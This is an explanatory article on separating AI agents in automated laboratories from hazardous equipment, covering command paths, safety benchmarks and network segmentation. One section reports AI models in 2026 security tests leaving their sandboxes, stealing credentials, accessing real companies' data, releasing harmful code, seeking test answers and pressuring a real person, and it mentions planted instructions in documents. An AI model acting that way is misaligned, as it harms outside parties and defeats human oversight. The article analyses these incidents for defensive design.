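# Keeping AI Agents in Automated Laboratories Away from Equipment That Can Cause Physical Harm

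## How does an AI agent come to control equipment in a laboratory?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) divides such a laboratory into digital tools that make predictions and propose experiments, and automated hardware that performs them. The idea predates the term, and *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) traces the first published system for optimising chemical reactions to 1988. That system used a robot arm and a light-absorbance instrument to run reactions, measure the yield and adjust the next attempt.

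Most earlier automated laboratory systems picked values from ranges that scientists had fixed beforehand. An optimiser set to search between 20 and 80 °C, for example, could not choose 140 °C. An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. It can write the procedure itself, and sometimes the code that runs it. The equipment it controls may be a pipette, but it may also be a furnace, a pump or a robot arm, in which case a mistaken or manipulated instruction can injure somebody, start a fire or release something toxic. People who build these laboratories therefore have to decide which barriers to put between the agent and the equipment.

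### Two laboratories of 2026

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe its six agents. Four of them design procedures, search the literature, keep track of reagents and suggest improvements when results are poor. Another writes the code that controls the hardware, and the last schedules the code, runs it and checks the results. Pipettes and robot arms carry samples between heaters, a centrifuge, a DNA sequencer and thermal cyclers, which heat and cool small tubes on a programme. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, for China Science Daily, reports that one cycle of writing data into DNA and reading it back took 11,382 hardware operations.

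People built and configured the AutoDNA laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies and stepped in after a few equipment failures, according to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. Turner also reports an objection from the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who thinks the design leaves the human operator out of the loop. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need further guardrails, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause an experiment in progress.

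An agent has less to do in the laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes one-armed robots in glass cases there, a track that carries samples between them and a large screen showing the day's schedule. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to this laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein in cell extract. In six months the laboratory ran 480 plates holding 29,527 different mixtures, and the cost per gram fell 40% below the best published figure. GPT-5 filled in a structured description of each plate and never sent commands directly to an instrument. A validation program rejected descriptions that broke the rules on layout or reagent volume, and Ginkgo's Catalyst software turned the rest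 into instrument steps. People prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials, and Ginkgo's founders told Michigan Public that humans still have to supply the questions and the constraints.

Both laboratories handle tiny volumes of mostly mild liquids, so they are poor guides to the worst that could happen. The A-Lab in Berkeley is more relevant because it bakes powders in industrial ovens overnight with nobody in the room (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). Large research facilities are also starting to use agents. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an agent that sets up X-ray experiments, runs them and adjusts them midway. It came from a project that involved the SLAC national accelerator laboratory in California.

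### The path of one command

Suppose an agent decides to heat a reactor to 140 °C. The path below is typical, though many sites merge or skip a link.

The agent outputs text that names a device, an action and a number. AutoDNA's code-writing agent reads an instrument's documentation and represents the instrument as a few named services, which for a thermal cycler are setting the temperature and starting the run. An order is easiest to stop while it is still text. The agent may drop the step when it reviews its plan, a scientist may read the plan and reject it, or a trial run in simulation may fail. AutoDNA simulates its code before running it, and Turner's example of a mistake this might catch is an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument.

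A scheduler then decides when the order runs and on which machine. It can refuse an order that breaks a rule, and an operator watching the queue can pause it. Rescheduling can also change the order itself. When a heater is busy, for example, AutoDNA's agents rewrite the job for a free thermal cycler. This makes sense for throughput, but any temperature limit set for the heater must then be applied to the thermal cycler too.

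The request then goes to the instrument PC, the computer that runs one laboratory instrument, which the vendor usually supplies or specifies. Its software translates the request into messages for the instrument. An operator at the keyboard can cancel the run, and the vendor's program may reject a value outside the approved method. However, anyone else with a login to this PC can send the same order directly, bypassing any rule that exists only in the scheduler.

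In some laboratories, commands take a shorter path to the equipment. In the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, one laboratory computer runs scripts that send commands to each device. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* reports that researchers there wrote safety checks into their own scripts, such as a 10-milligram limit on a dose of powder. The checks were scattered through the scripts, and a researcher could easily forget one.

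The controller is the device that drives actuators directly. In industry it is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. In a laboratory it is more likely to be a circuit board inside the hotplate or furnace. It reads a temperature sensor, compares the reading with the target, and raises or cuts the power. Many controllers also have an upper limit in their firmware, the software built into the device. The Hein Lab's hotplate has one, and a limit below 140 °C would stop the order. Such a limit covers only one device. As Wattoo and colleagues point out, a robot arm may reject coordinates that would drive it into the ground but accept coordinates that drive it into another arm.

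The last component in the chain is the heater. It is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into a physical effect, as motors, valves and laser shutters do. The heater acts on any signal it receives, and only cutting its power will stop it. This can be done by a person using the emergency stop or by a safety system, a set of sensors, logic and final elements used only to bring equipment to a safe state. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT). Here, OT covers the instrument PC, the controller and the wiring between them.

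Information is lost along this path. The agent may have a full record of what the reactor contains, while the controller receives only a target temperature, such as 140 °C. That temperature is unremarkable in an open oil bath, but in a sealed vessel of water it produces about three and a half times atmospheric pressure, and a more volatile solvent would produce more. A correct command can also lead to overheating if the temperature sensor slips out of the reactor, because the controller then reads the temperature of the cool room air and keeps heating.

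Several of the stops above work only if someone is present and awake. Tobias and Wahab place most current self-driving laboratories at the third of five levels of autonomy, where people intervene only when something abnormal happens. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night at the A-Lab, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. This is a reasonable way to rescue an experiment but a weak defence against a fire, and the student's remote login adds another way to gain access to the equipment.

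### Equipment that can do harm

The table lists the main kinds of equipment, the part that a command would move, and the harm that could follow.

| Equipment | What a command moves | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Furnaces, ovens and hotplates | Heating elements | Burns, fire, toxic fumes, a reaction that heats itself out of control |
| Pressure vessels | Heaters, pumps, gas valves | Bursting, flying fragments, release of hot or toxic contents |
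| Robot arms and mobile robots | Motors and grippers | Blows and crushed hands, broken glass, spills |
| Lasers and X-ray sources | Shutters and power supplies | Permanent eye damage, burns, ignition, radiation dose |
| Gas and solvent lines | Valves and pumps | Explosion, poisoning, suffocation where an inert gas displaces air |
| Building ventilation | Fans and dampers | Loss of fume-hood airflow, spread of vapours or microbes to other rooms |

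These harms can be severe even in laboratories without automation. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Incident examples* includes a hotplate malfunction, a fluorine leak from a gas cabinet, a pressure vessel failure and a molten salt bath explosion. At the University of Hawaii, static electricity ignited a pressurised tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. The University of Hawaii faced a fine of $115,500 for 15 safety violations, according to University of Houston's *Incidentally Reporting Lab Incidents*.

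The hazards differ by field. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in self-driving laboratories, rates heat and toxic substances as the high risks in chemistry, biological agents in biology, and heat and moving machinery in materials science. It also cites flash Joule heating as an example of how short the time to react can be. This process sends a burst of current through a sample and passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. No operator can intervene that quickly, so any protection has to be in place before the command arrives.

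Ventilation deserves more attention than it usually gets. It is seldom part of the experiment, but it is often the last protection when something else has failed. A solvent leak that may be a nuisance under a working fume hood can poison people or ignite when the fan is off. Closing a damper in one room may also affect people elsewhere in the building who don't know an experiment is running.

### A thin accident record

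Public evidence of accidents in automated laboratories is sparse, and the best-documented cases are small. Wattoo and colleagues report that a glass door on the Hein Lab's powder-dosing device has broken more than once because a programmer forgot to include the instruction to open it before the robot arm moved in. They also report that if a script omits the step that collects a vial, that vial collides with the next one. A researcher in the same laboratory recalled driving the arm into nearby equipment. None of these accounts mentions an injury. The errors were made by human programmers, but an agent that writes code can leave out a line just as easily.

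*Safe-SDL* lists more serious types of event: reactions that overheated under AI-recommended conditions until the cooling could not keep up, robot collisions, misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and lapses in biological containment. It gives no date, site or injury for any of them, so the list is useful for designing tests but provides almost no basis for estimating how often these events happen. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article that compares these laboratories with self-driving cars, warns of potential accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. This is a judgement about where the field is heading as laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry.

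Other papers describe weaknesses that could make a small fault serious. According to *PREVENT* (2025), the distance and force sensors on laboratory robots do not detect a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill in the robot's way, and the lithium-ion batteries of mobile robots can explode in a fire. *Chemist Eye* (2025) adds that autonomous robots might keep working through a fire until someone shuts them down by hand. The nearest real case is a 2021 fire at a London warehouse of the online grocer Ocado, which began when three robots collided. Press accounts of it are held in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems. A laboratory robot in a similar collision might be carrying a flammable solvent.

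The short list does not prove safety, because there are still few self-driving laboratories and most are new. Universities generally require staff to report every incident, but internal reports may never become public.

### How a laboratory differs from a plant

Industry has decades of practice in keeping computers from damaging machinery, and much of it applies to laboratories. But a chemical plant may run the same equipment for years, with engineers reviewing each change, while a self-driving laboratory may add a new pump one week and a different robotic arm the next. Wattoo and colleagues describe these laboratories as "perennially in prototyping mode" and expect more programming errors there than in a factory. Early on at the A-Lab, the team attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

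Each change to a laboratory can make an existing safeguard wrong. RABIT, a tool built by Wattoo and colleagues, checks every command against written rules before a device receives it, which requires a description of each device. One Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering the descriptions, and the developers spent about four more correcting errors, including a location entered with a minus sign instead of a plus. A plant might need to do this work only once in several years, but a laboratory that rearranges its benches every week would have to redo some of it every week, and the descriptions could easily fall out of date. Laboratories can also stop using safeguards altogether. Staff at another laboratory in the same university told the RABIT team that they had stopped using their safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions.

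Staffing also differs, since few research groups employ a control engineer. *Chemist Eye* observes that self-driving laboratories attract engineers and computer scientists who may lack a chemist's safety training, and the Hein Lab's programming tools are meant to let students with no background in networks or hardware automate their work. The network is often a problem too, because vendors commonly want remote access to service their instruments, and a laboratory may share its campus network with offices, student laptops and the building's own control systems. These conditions are familiar in universities, but nobody seems to have counted how many automated laboratories have them.

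### Three degrees of separation

Barriers between an agent and a piece of equipment fall into three degrees, according to what a bad command could still do.

An agent has *no route to the equipment* when no chain of devices, accounts or services can carry a message from the agent to the actuator. People can still operate the equipment, and they can follow an agent's written suggestion if they judge it sound. Even an agent that was never given a tool for controlling the ventilation has a route to it if the agent can reach a computer that can reach the fans.

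On a *checked route*, the agent's request must pass a checkpoint that compares it with fixed rules and can refuse it. Ginkgo's validation program is an example, although its rules mainly test whether a design is well formed and whether the machines can perform it. A request can pass both tests and still be dangerous. A checked route can block only the requests its rules prohibit, and it gives no protection if the agent can reach the equipment by a route that bypasses the checkpoint.

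The remaining degree is *a route whose worst effect is physically limited*. Whatever the agent sends, the equipment cannot do serious harm because of how it is built. The heater may be too weak to pass 150 °C, a cut-out that no network message can reset may open the power circuit, or the reaction may be as small as Ginkgo's, at 20 microlitres. *Safe-SDL* recommends this approach for high-temperature work, starting with a cap on the total energy available for release. A route belongs to this degree if the equipment could not do serious harm even if every piece of software along the path were wrong or hostile. A hotplate's temperature ceiling passes this test if a person must set it by hand on the device, but it is only a check if a message from the instrument PC can raise it.

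One device can have more than one of these protections, and a reactor heater should probably have both a checked route and a physical limit. Each protection has a drawback. Cutting the route gives up the automation that the laboratory was built for, and a check has to be updated whenever the equipment changes. A physical limit rules out some legitimate experiments as well as dangerous ones, since a heater that cannot pass 150 °C cannot run a reaction that needs 200 °C.

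## Can the agent's own judgment serve as the barrier?

An agent with good judgment would be a more selective barrier than a fixed limit or a list of rules. Because it can take into account what a vessel contains, it could allow 140 °C in an open oil bath and refuse the same temperature in a sealed vessel of water.

An agent's own judgment can serve as the barrier only if the agent recognises hazards that nobody has pointed out and stays within its assignment even when the assignment is going badly. Researchers have measured hazard recognition with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Most of the evidence on whether agents stay within their assignments comes from security tests that went wrong in 2026 at two AI companies and a government institute.

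### Recognising a hazard

Early benchmarks resembled written safety exams. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compares its own test with these older ones, including LabSafety Bench (2024), which has 3,128 items in text and pictures but none that put the model in the position of a robot at a bench. A model can correctly answer that mixing acid and bleach releases chlorine and still fail to notice a bleach bottle next to a beaker of acid.

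LABSHIELD contains 164 tasks recorded at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Experts wrote the first tasks from the US workplace rules for laboratories, GPT-5.2 generated more under the same rules, and the researchers picked a balanced set. Each task has one of four risk ratings. The robot may do harmless tasks unaided, must check its work on low-risk tasks, must stop and alert a person on moderate-risk tasks, and must refuse high-risk tasks.

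More than 30 models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In an open exercise, the models then listed what was unsafe, what could go wrong and what the robot should do. The safety score averages ten measures from this exercise. People with relevant training took the same test. No robot acted on any of the answers.

| Who took the test | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (of 100) | Dangerous tasks rated too mildly (%) |
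|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32b (built for robots) | 74.1 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.1 | 17.6 | 97.1 |

The six models score within five points of each other on multiple choice, but their safety scores range from 17.6 to 53.7. Multiple-choice questions list the hazard among their options, whereas an agent in a laboratory has to identify it without a list. Gemini-3-Pro did best on the dangerous tasks but still underestimated the danger in nearly a quarter of them. The human score is probably slightly too high, because the people who took the test were annotators, as were those who wrote the reference answers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

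False alarms matter too. GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors on the annotators' lists, but only about 42% of the factors it named were on those lists. Some of the others may be real hazards that the annotators missed. If most are false alarms, an agent like this would halt many safe experiments, and staff who switched off their safety sensors because of false alarms would soon bypass the agent too.

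The models also had trouble with glass. Sun and colleagues mapped the models' attention across images and found that most of it went to opaque, high-contrast objects and little to transparent containers, which usually hold the chemicals in a chemistry laboratory.

A common suggestion is to have another model review the agent's plans. LABSHIELD incidentally tests this, because it used GPT-4o to grade plans for feasibility and safety. GPT-4o gave its own plans an average of 78.4, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. It gave human plans an average of 88.4, and 85.4% of those matched. A plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, so the 32.9% is too harsh a measure. Even so, a reviewer that scores models' plans almost as high as human plans will not catch many problems.

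Most of the models in LABSHIELD date from 2025, and later ones do better at laboratory work in general. *BEAKER* (2026), a November benchmark for models that run self-driving chemical laboratories, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall score of 40.8, its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 55.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 the top score of 59.2. These scores cover the whole job of running the laboratory, so they are weak evidence about safety alone.

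*LabOPBench* (October 2026) has a separate safety category and reports two scores for each model. GPT-5.5 had the highest safety scores, 42.9% and 50.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% and 40.5%, although it scored above 85% on questions about experiment notes. The safety category has only 21 questions, so each is worth almost five percentage points and the ranking means little. None of the eight models scored much above 50%, though, and that result is harder to dismiss.

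Some evidence is more favorable to the agent's judgment. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested 22 models on physical safety outside the laboratory and gave GPT-5.2 a risk rate of only 9.02% overall and 4.64% for equipment and environment. These are excellent results for a model whose safety score in LABSHIELD was the best but still mediocre. Its risk rates were higher for compliance with safety rules and overrides (32%) and for norms for working alongside people (about 41%). Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall risk rate of 69.41%, so a laboratory that switched to a cheaper model could lose most of this protection without changing anything else.

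Much of the difference between tests may be due to how visible the hazard is. *SayDo* (2026) has eleven robot tasks in which the instruction sounds harmless but the situation is dangerous. In one, the robot has just knocked over a culture and is told to put a tube standing in the spill into the rack. In another, the robot is holding a flammable aerosol over a hob it has just switched on and is told to put the can down. A filter on the wording of requests would pass both instructions, so the agent has to connect the request with what it did a moment earlier.

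### Safe plans and unsafe movements

A language model seldom moves a robot's joints itself. It usually relies on a control policy, a program trained to turn camera images into movements, to carry out steps such as pouring a solution. Even if the model's judgment about chemistry is good, the policy can still tilt the beaker too far.

*SafeLab*, a simulation benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this problem over 64 tasks, including handling liquids, operating instruments and rearranging glassware. Each run is scored on whether it reached the goal and whether it did so without a safety violation. In all three areas, the five policies tested had a safe success rate more than 30 percentage points below their overall success rate. An agent that checks only whether the task is complete would count those unsafe runs as successes.

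Training can close much of the gap. SafeLab left each policy unchanged and trained a small added program to correct its movements, rewarding safe execution. Safe success in simulation rose by 33.1 to 43.0 points. SafeLab also replayed 50 recorded runs on physical equipment without letting the robot adjust, and the result matched the simulated safety label in 86% of cases. This is accurate enough to weed out bad policies, but the simulator was wrong about seven of the 50 runs, and a laboratory would want to know how many of those seven it had labeled safe.

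Policies that completed more tasks were also no safer in simulated kitchens. In one group that *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but every policy's safety score fell between 48.9% and 52.0%. Nearly half of the successful runs were unsafe, for both weak and strong policies.

### Staying within bounds

An agent can recognise every hazard in the room and still do harm if it goes somewhere it was never meant to go. The fullest public account of this is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and regularly tests how well they can break into computers. In the tests that led to these incidents, the model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network.

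The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It used basic methods, including exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious incident, the model took credentials in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, the model released harmful code publicly, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

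The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. It looked only because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. People would notice a furnace fire, but a raised temperature limit or a silenced alarm could easily go undetected for three months, because neither has a visible effect until the protection is needed.

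The three incidents involved three different models. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, wrote in its reasoning that the systems were real and carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 noted early on that releasing the code would be wrong if the internet were real, but then returned to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken into a company's application.

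OpenAI (2026) had reported nine days earlier that its models got out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI described another misconfigured environment that had let models reach the public internet in a later post about tests run by outside partners. In August, the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them aimed at real people.

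The isolation failed for a different reason each time. Anthropic had no isolation in place, OpenAI's models got through the isolation it had, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because nobody had been sure that earlier models needed such an instruction.

These reports are a poor basis for estimating how often a laboratory's own agent will overstep. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while ten in 122 is about one in twelve. The conditions differed in almost every respect, including how hard the task was and whether the agent had an open connection.

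### Reaching industrial equipment

None of those incidents involved machinery. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a test that did, which the consultancy Booz Allen published in October 2026. In an isolated laboratory with industrial control equipment, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they took just over 16 minutes to reach the industrial control network.

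Booz Allen sells security services and built the scenarios itself, so the result deserves some caution. The 16 minutes also exclude the time needed to breach the edge of the network. But the systems were unfamiliar to the models, so a laboratory should not assume that its home-made set-up is too odd for an agent to work out. A graduate student might also need about 16 minutes to wake up, read an alert and log in to look through the cameras.

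The same speed can also help defenders. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) used an AI-aided system called ALOHA to strengthen the defences of a simulated water treatment plant. Preparing the defence against one attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack typically takes weeks. Few research groups employ anyone to run such exercises, so for now this approach probably helps water companies more than chemistry departments.

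### What carries over to an agent doing chemistry

All of these results come from security exercises. People told the models to break into something and, in the company and AISI tests, switched off some of the models' usual safeguards. Anthropic reports that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and it found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. An agent asked to raise the yield of a reaction has not been told to attack anybody, and these incidents don't show that it will start breaking into the building's network.

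Almost the same mistaken belief about isolation can arise in laboratories, which also tell agents that nothing is real. AutoDNA runs its code in simulation before running it on the instruments. This is good practice, but the same agent then writes the same kind of command for a simulated heater and an actual one. If someone leaves the actual heater connected during a trial run, an agent that believes it is simulated has reason to try things it would otherwise avoid. Odd readings may not correct that belief. A model that took the year 2026 as proof of a simulation could also take a strange temperature as proof, when the sensor has actually slipped out of the reactor.

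Persistence probably carries over as well, though the evidence is less direct. AISI lists task difficulty as one of several contributing factors, and sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards overstepping. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led its agents to believe there was no solution within the intended scope. In others, they overstepped even though they had everything they needed. Chemistry has plenty of tasks that cannot succeed as set, such as reaching a yield that the reaction will never give. People buy agents partly because they look for workarounds. When AutoDNA's agents find a heater busy and rewrite the job for a free thermal cycler, they are doing what the laboratory wants. Using a neighbouring group's furnace, or raising a limit that keeps rejecting the request, is the same kind of workaround taken too far. An agent can only tell the difference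 if someone has told it where its assignment ends.

Clearer instructions would help. Anthropic had put no limits on where its models could search, and it thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had listed what was in scope. In LABSHIELD, Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions, and the safety performance of the two models they tried this on fell substantially. A laboratory should therefore name the equipment that is off-limits, including the ventilation, and state whether a run is real. This takes only a few lines of text, but it shows how much the agent's judgment depends on the instructions including this information and on the information being true.

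The absence of an instruction to attack is reassuring only while the laboratory controls the chemistry agent's instructions. An agent reads papers, supplier documents and instrument manuals, any of which could contain text planted to redirect it. AISI's agents tried to plant such text for other AI systems to pick up. If planted text tells the laboratory's agent to attack and the agent follows it, the agent's judgment is no longer a barrier, because the attacker has changed that judgment. The same weakness exists without an attacker, because an agent that has misread a label will use that misreading both to plan the step and to decide whether the step is safe.

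### Do newer models stop more often?

The problem may shrink as models improve. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model carried on, while the newest stopped without being told to. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving more appropriately, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident. It adds that even the newest model went further than it should have.

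AISI's figures complicate the trend because Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in 35 and accounted for the other two actions, both in a single run. This is also weak evidence against Mythos 5, because most of its 17 actions came from one agent following one line of activity. The two reports cover too few cases to show whether newer models are more restrained, but they show that a newer model can do much more once it starts taking unsanctioned actions. One of AISI's agents invented several identities to pressure a real person, which was more extensive than anything AISI had expected.

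It is quite possible that a model from 2027 will recognise hazards as well as a trained chemist and stop whenever it should, but a laboratory would still struggle to know that it had such a model. One of AutoDNA's cycles took 11,382 hardware operations. If each of them called for a judgment and the agent were wrong once in 10,000, the laboratory could expect about one wrong judgment per cycle. Most such errors would only ruin a sample. But the difference between an agent that errs once in 10,000 judgments and one that errs once in 1,000 matters a lot for a furnace running overnight, and a benchmark of 164 tasks, let alone one of 21 questions, is too small to detect it.

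The agent's judgment is still useful. It can drop a dangerous step before it reaches the equipment, and it may notice a bad combination of solvent and vessel that no fixed rule covers. But a laboratory should not relax another barrier because the agent seems sensible. AISI drew the same lesson for its own tests, and now intends to limit in advance what a model could do if it acted beyond its remit. For a reactor heater, this means that a check outside the model, or the hardware, must enforce the maximum temperature at a setting the agent cannot change.

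## How should the laboratory network be divided?

A temperature limit stored outside the model protects a reactor only if the agent cannot access the computer that stores the limit. On a flat network, which has no internal barriers, every device can connect to every other, including that computer. Segmentation blocks most of those connections, so each device can reach only the devices it needs to communicate with.

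Segmentation controls where an agent's messages can go, but it does not check whether they are safe. A well-divided network will still deliver a command to heat a sealed vessel of water to 140 °C if the command arrives by a permitted route. The aim is to give the agent only one route to the equipment, so that it cannot avoid the checks on that route.

### The Purdue model

The Purdue model sorts the devices on an industrial network by how close they are to the physical process. It is still widely accepted, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published on 3 December 2025.

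| Level | In industry | Rough equivalent in a laboratory | Examples of AI use from CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, heater, valve | Source of training data |
| 1 | Controllers, such as PLCs | Circuit board inside a furnace | Small models that spot anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Screens and software that supervise one process | Instrument PC | Models that warn of early equipment faults |
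| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Scheduler, experiment database | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Office computers, campus network | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows or analyse data |

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a computer at level 4 cannot contact anything at level 2, 1 or 0 (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023; US National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST] publication SP 800-82). An agent on an office server would have to go through a service at level 3 to reach a furnace, and that service is a natural place for a checkpoint.

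Laboratories fit the model loosely. In the Hein Lab, levels 2 and 3 share the computer that runs the researchers' scripts. The model also puts very different equipment on the same level. The PC that runs a microscope and the PC that runs a furnace are both at level 2, although the furnace is far more likely to start a fire.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems deal with this by grouping devices into zones according to risk. Zones are connected by conduits, which the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) defines as groups of communication channels with common security requirements. The furnace PC and the microscope PC can go into separate zones, with stricter security requirements for the conduit to the furnace.

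In ISA's procedure, the owner first defines the system to protect, then splits it into zones and conduits. The owner next assesses the risk and sets a target security level for each zone and conduit, then documents the requirements.

The security levels describe the kind of violation a zone should withstand. According to ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards, level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control, and level 4 adds extended resources and high motivation. The target level can differ from the level a product is capable of and the level the installation achieves. A controller capable of level 3 may achieve much less if nobody turns on its security functions.

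These definitions are based on human attackers and fit AI agents awkwardly. An agent that goes where it shouldn't while trying to increase yield does not intend an attack, which would put it at level 1 by motive. It would rank higher by skill, since the models in Booz Allen's test reached an unfamiliar industrial control network within minutes. A laboratory should probably set its target by skill, which would mean at least level 3 for furnaces and gas lines.

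### Boundaries between zones

A firewall at the edge of a zone should refuse every connection that no rule permits, a policy called default deny. A firewall that only blocks listed connections fails as soon as somebody plugs in a device that the list doesn't cover, and a self-driving laboratory may add a device every week.

The rules should cover traffic in both directions. Stouffer and colleagues note that practices for traffic leaving a control network vary widely, and they suggest making the outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones. In 2026, Anthropic's test models reached real companies through outbound internet access they were not supposed to have.

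A buffer zone, often called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, should separate the office network from the control network. In the designs Stouffer and colleagues describe, all traffic between the two networks goes through services in this zone. A laboratory could keep a copy of its results there, along with the command gateway, which checks each request from the agent before an instrument acts on it. The machines in the buffer zone can be reached from outside the control network, so they need the most careful monitoring and the fastest updates.

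*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners published in January 2026, recommends that all connections between the control network and outside systems be started from inside the control network. The network then needs no ports open to incoming connections.

A laboratory can use a one-way gateway, also called a data diode, for data that only has to leave a network. The hardware physically cannot send anything back, so a mistake in the settings cannot let traffic through the other way, as it can with a firewall. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of a gateway between levels 2 and 3, which can protect levels 0 to 2 from a security breach at a higher level.

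A one-way gateway, or data diode, suits sending temperature logs, camera images and alarm states out of the laboratory network, but it cannot also bring experiments in. Adding a second diode for inbound experiments does not solve this safely, because a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, and a dangerous instruction could pass through as easily as a safe one. NCSC warns against such pairs when software on the trusted side has to process the untrusted content.

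An air gap goes further and leaves no network connection. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide published with four US government departments and agencies, warns that people can bridge air gaps and that isolation can create a false sense of security. Someone still has to move files in and out, usually on a USB stick, which can carry harmful software. An air gap could work well for a ventilation system that rarely needs new settings, but an air-gapped instrument in a self-driving laboratory would need a person to carry every result out and every new experiment in.

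### The December 2025 guidance on AI

CISA's guidance on AI has four voluntary principles. CISA wrote them for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, but most of the advice also applies to laboratories.

*Understand AI* describes ways AI can fail around machinery. A model may produce false information, follow instructions an attacker planted in its input, or become less accurate when the process changes. False alarms can distract operators, and people who rely on the system may forget how to run the equipment by hand. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against another sensor or their own senses. In a laboratory, this could mean reading a separate thermometer before accepting the temperature an agent reports for a reactor.

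*Consider AI use in the OT domain* advises owners to check whether the job needs AI, since an established method may be enough. It also tells them to keep control of their data and to require vendors to disclose any AI in their products. Owners should be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor.

*Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks* recommends that owners assign clear roles and test the AI on equipment that is not in production, first in simple set-ups and later with real hardware, before giving it access to live systems.

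*Embed oversight and failsafe practices* recommends that owners log the AI's inputs and outputs, define safe operating bounds, and prepare a way to bypass or replace the AI. The logs should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. People remain responsible for physical safety, and CISA states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

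CISA is similarly cautious in where it places AI on the Purdue levels. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the control network.

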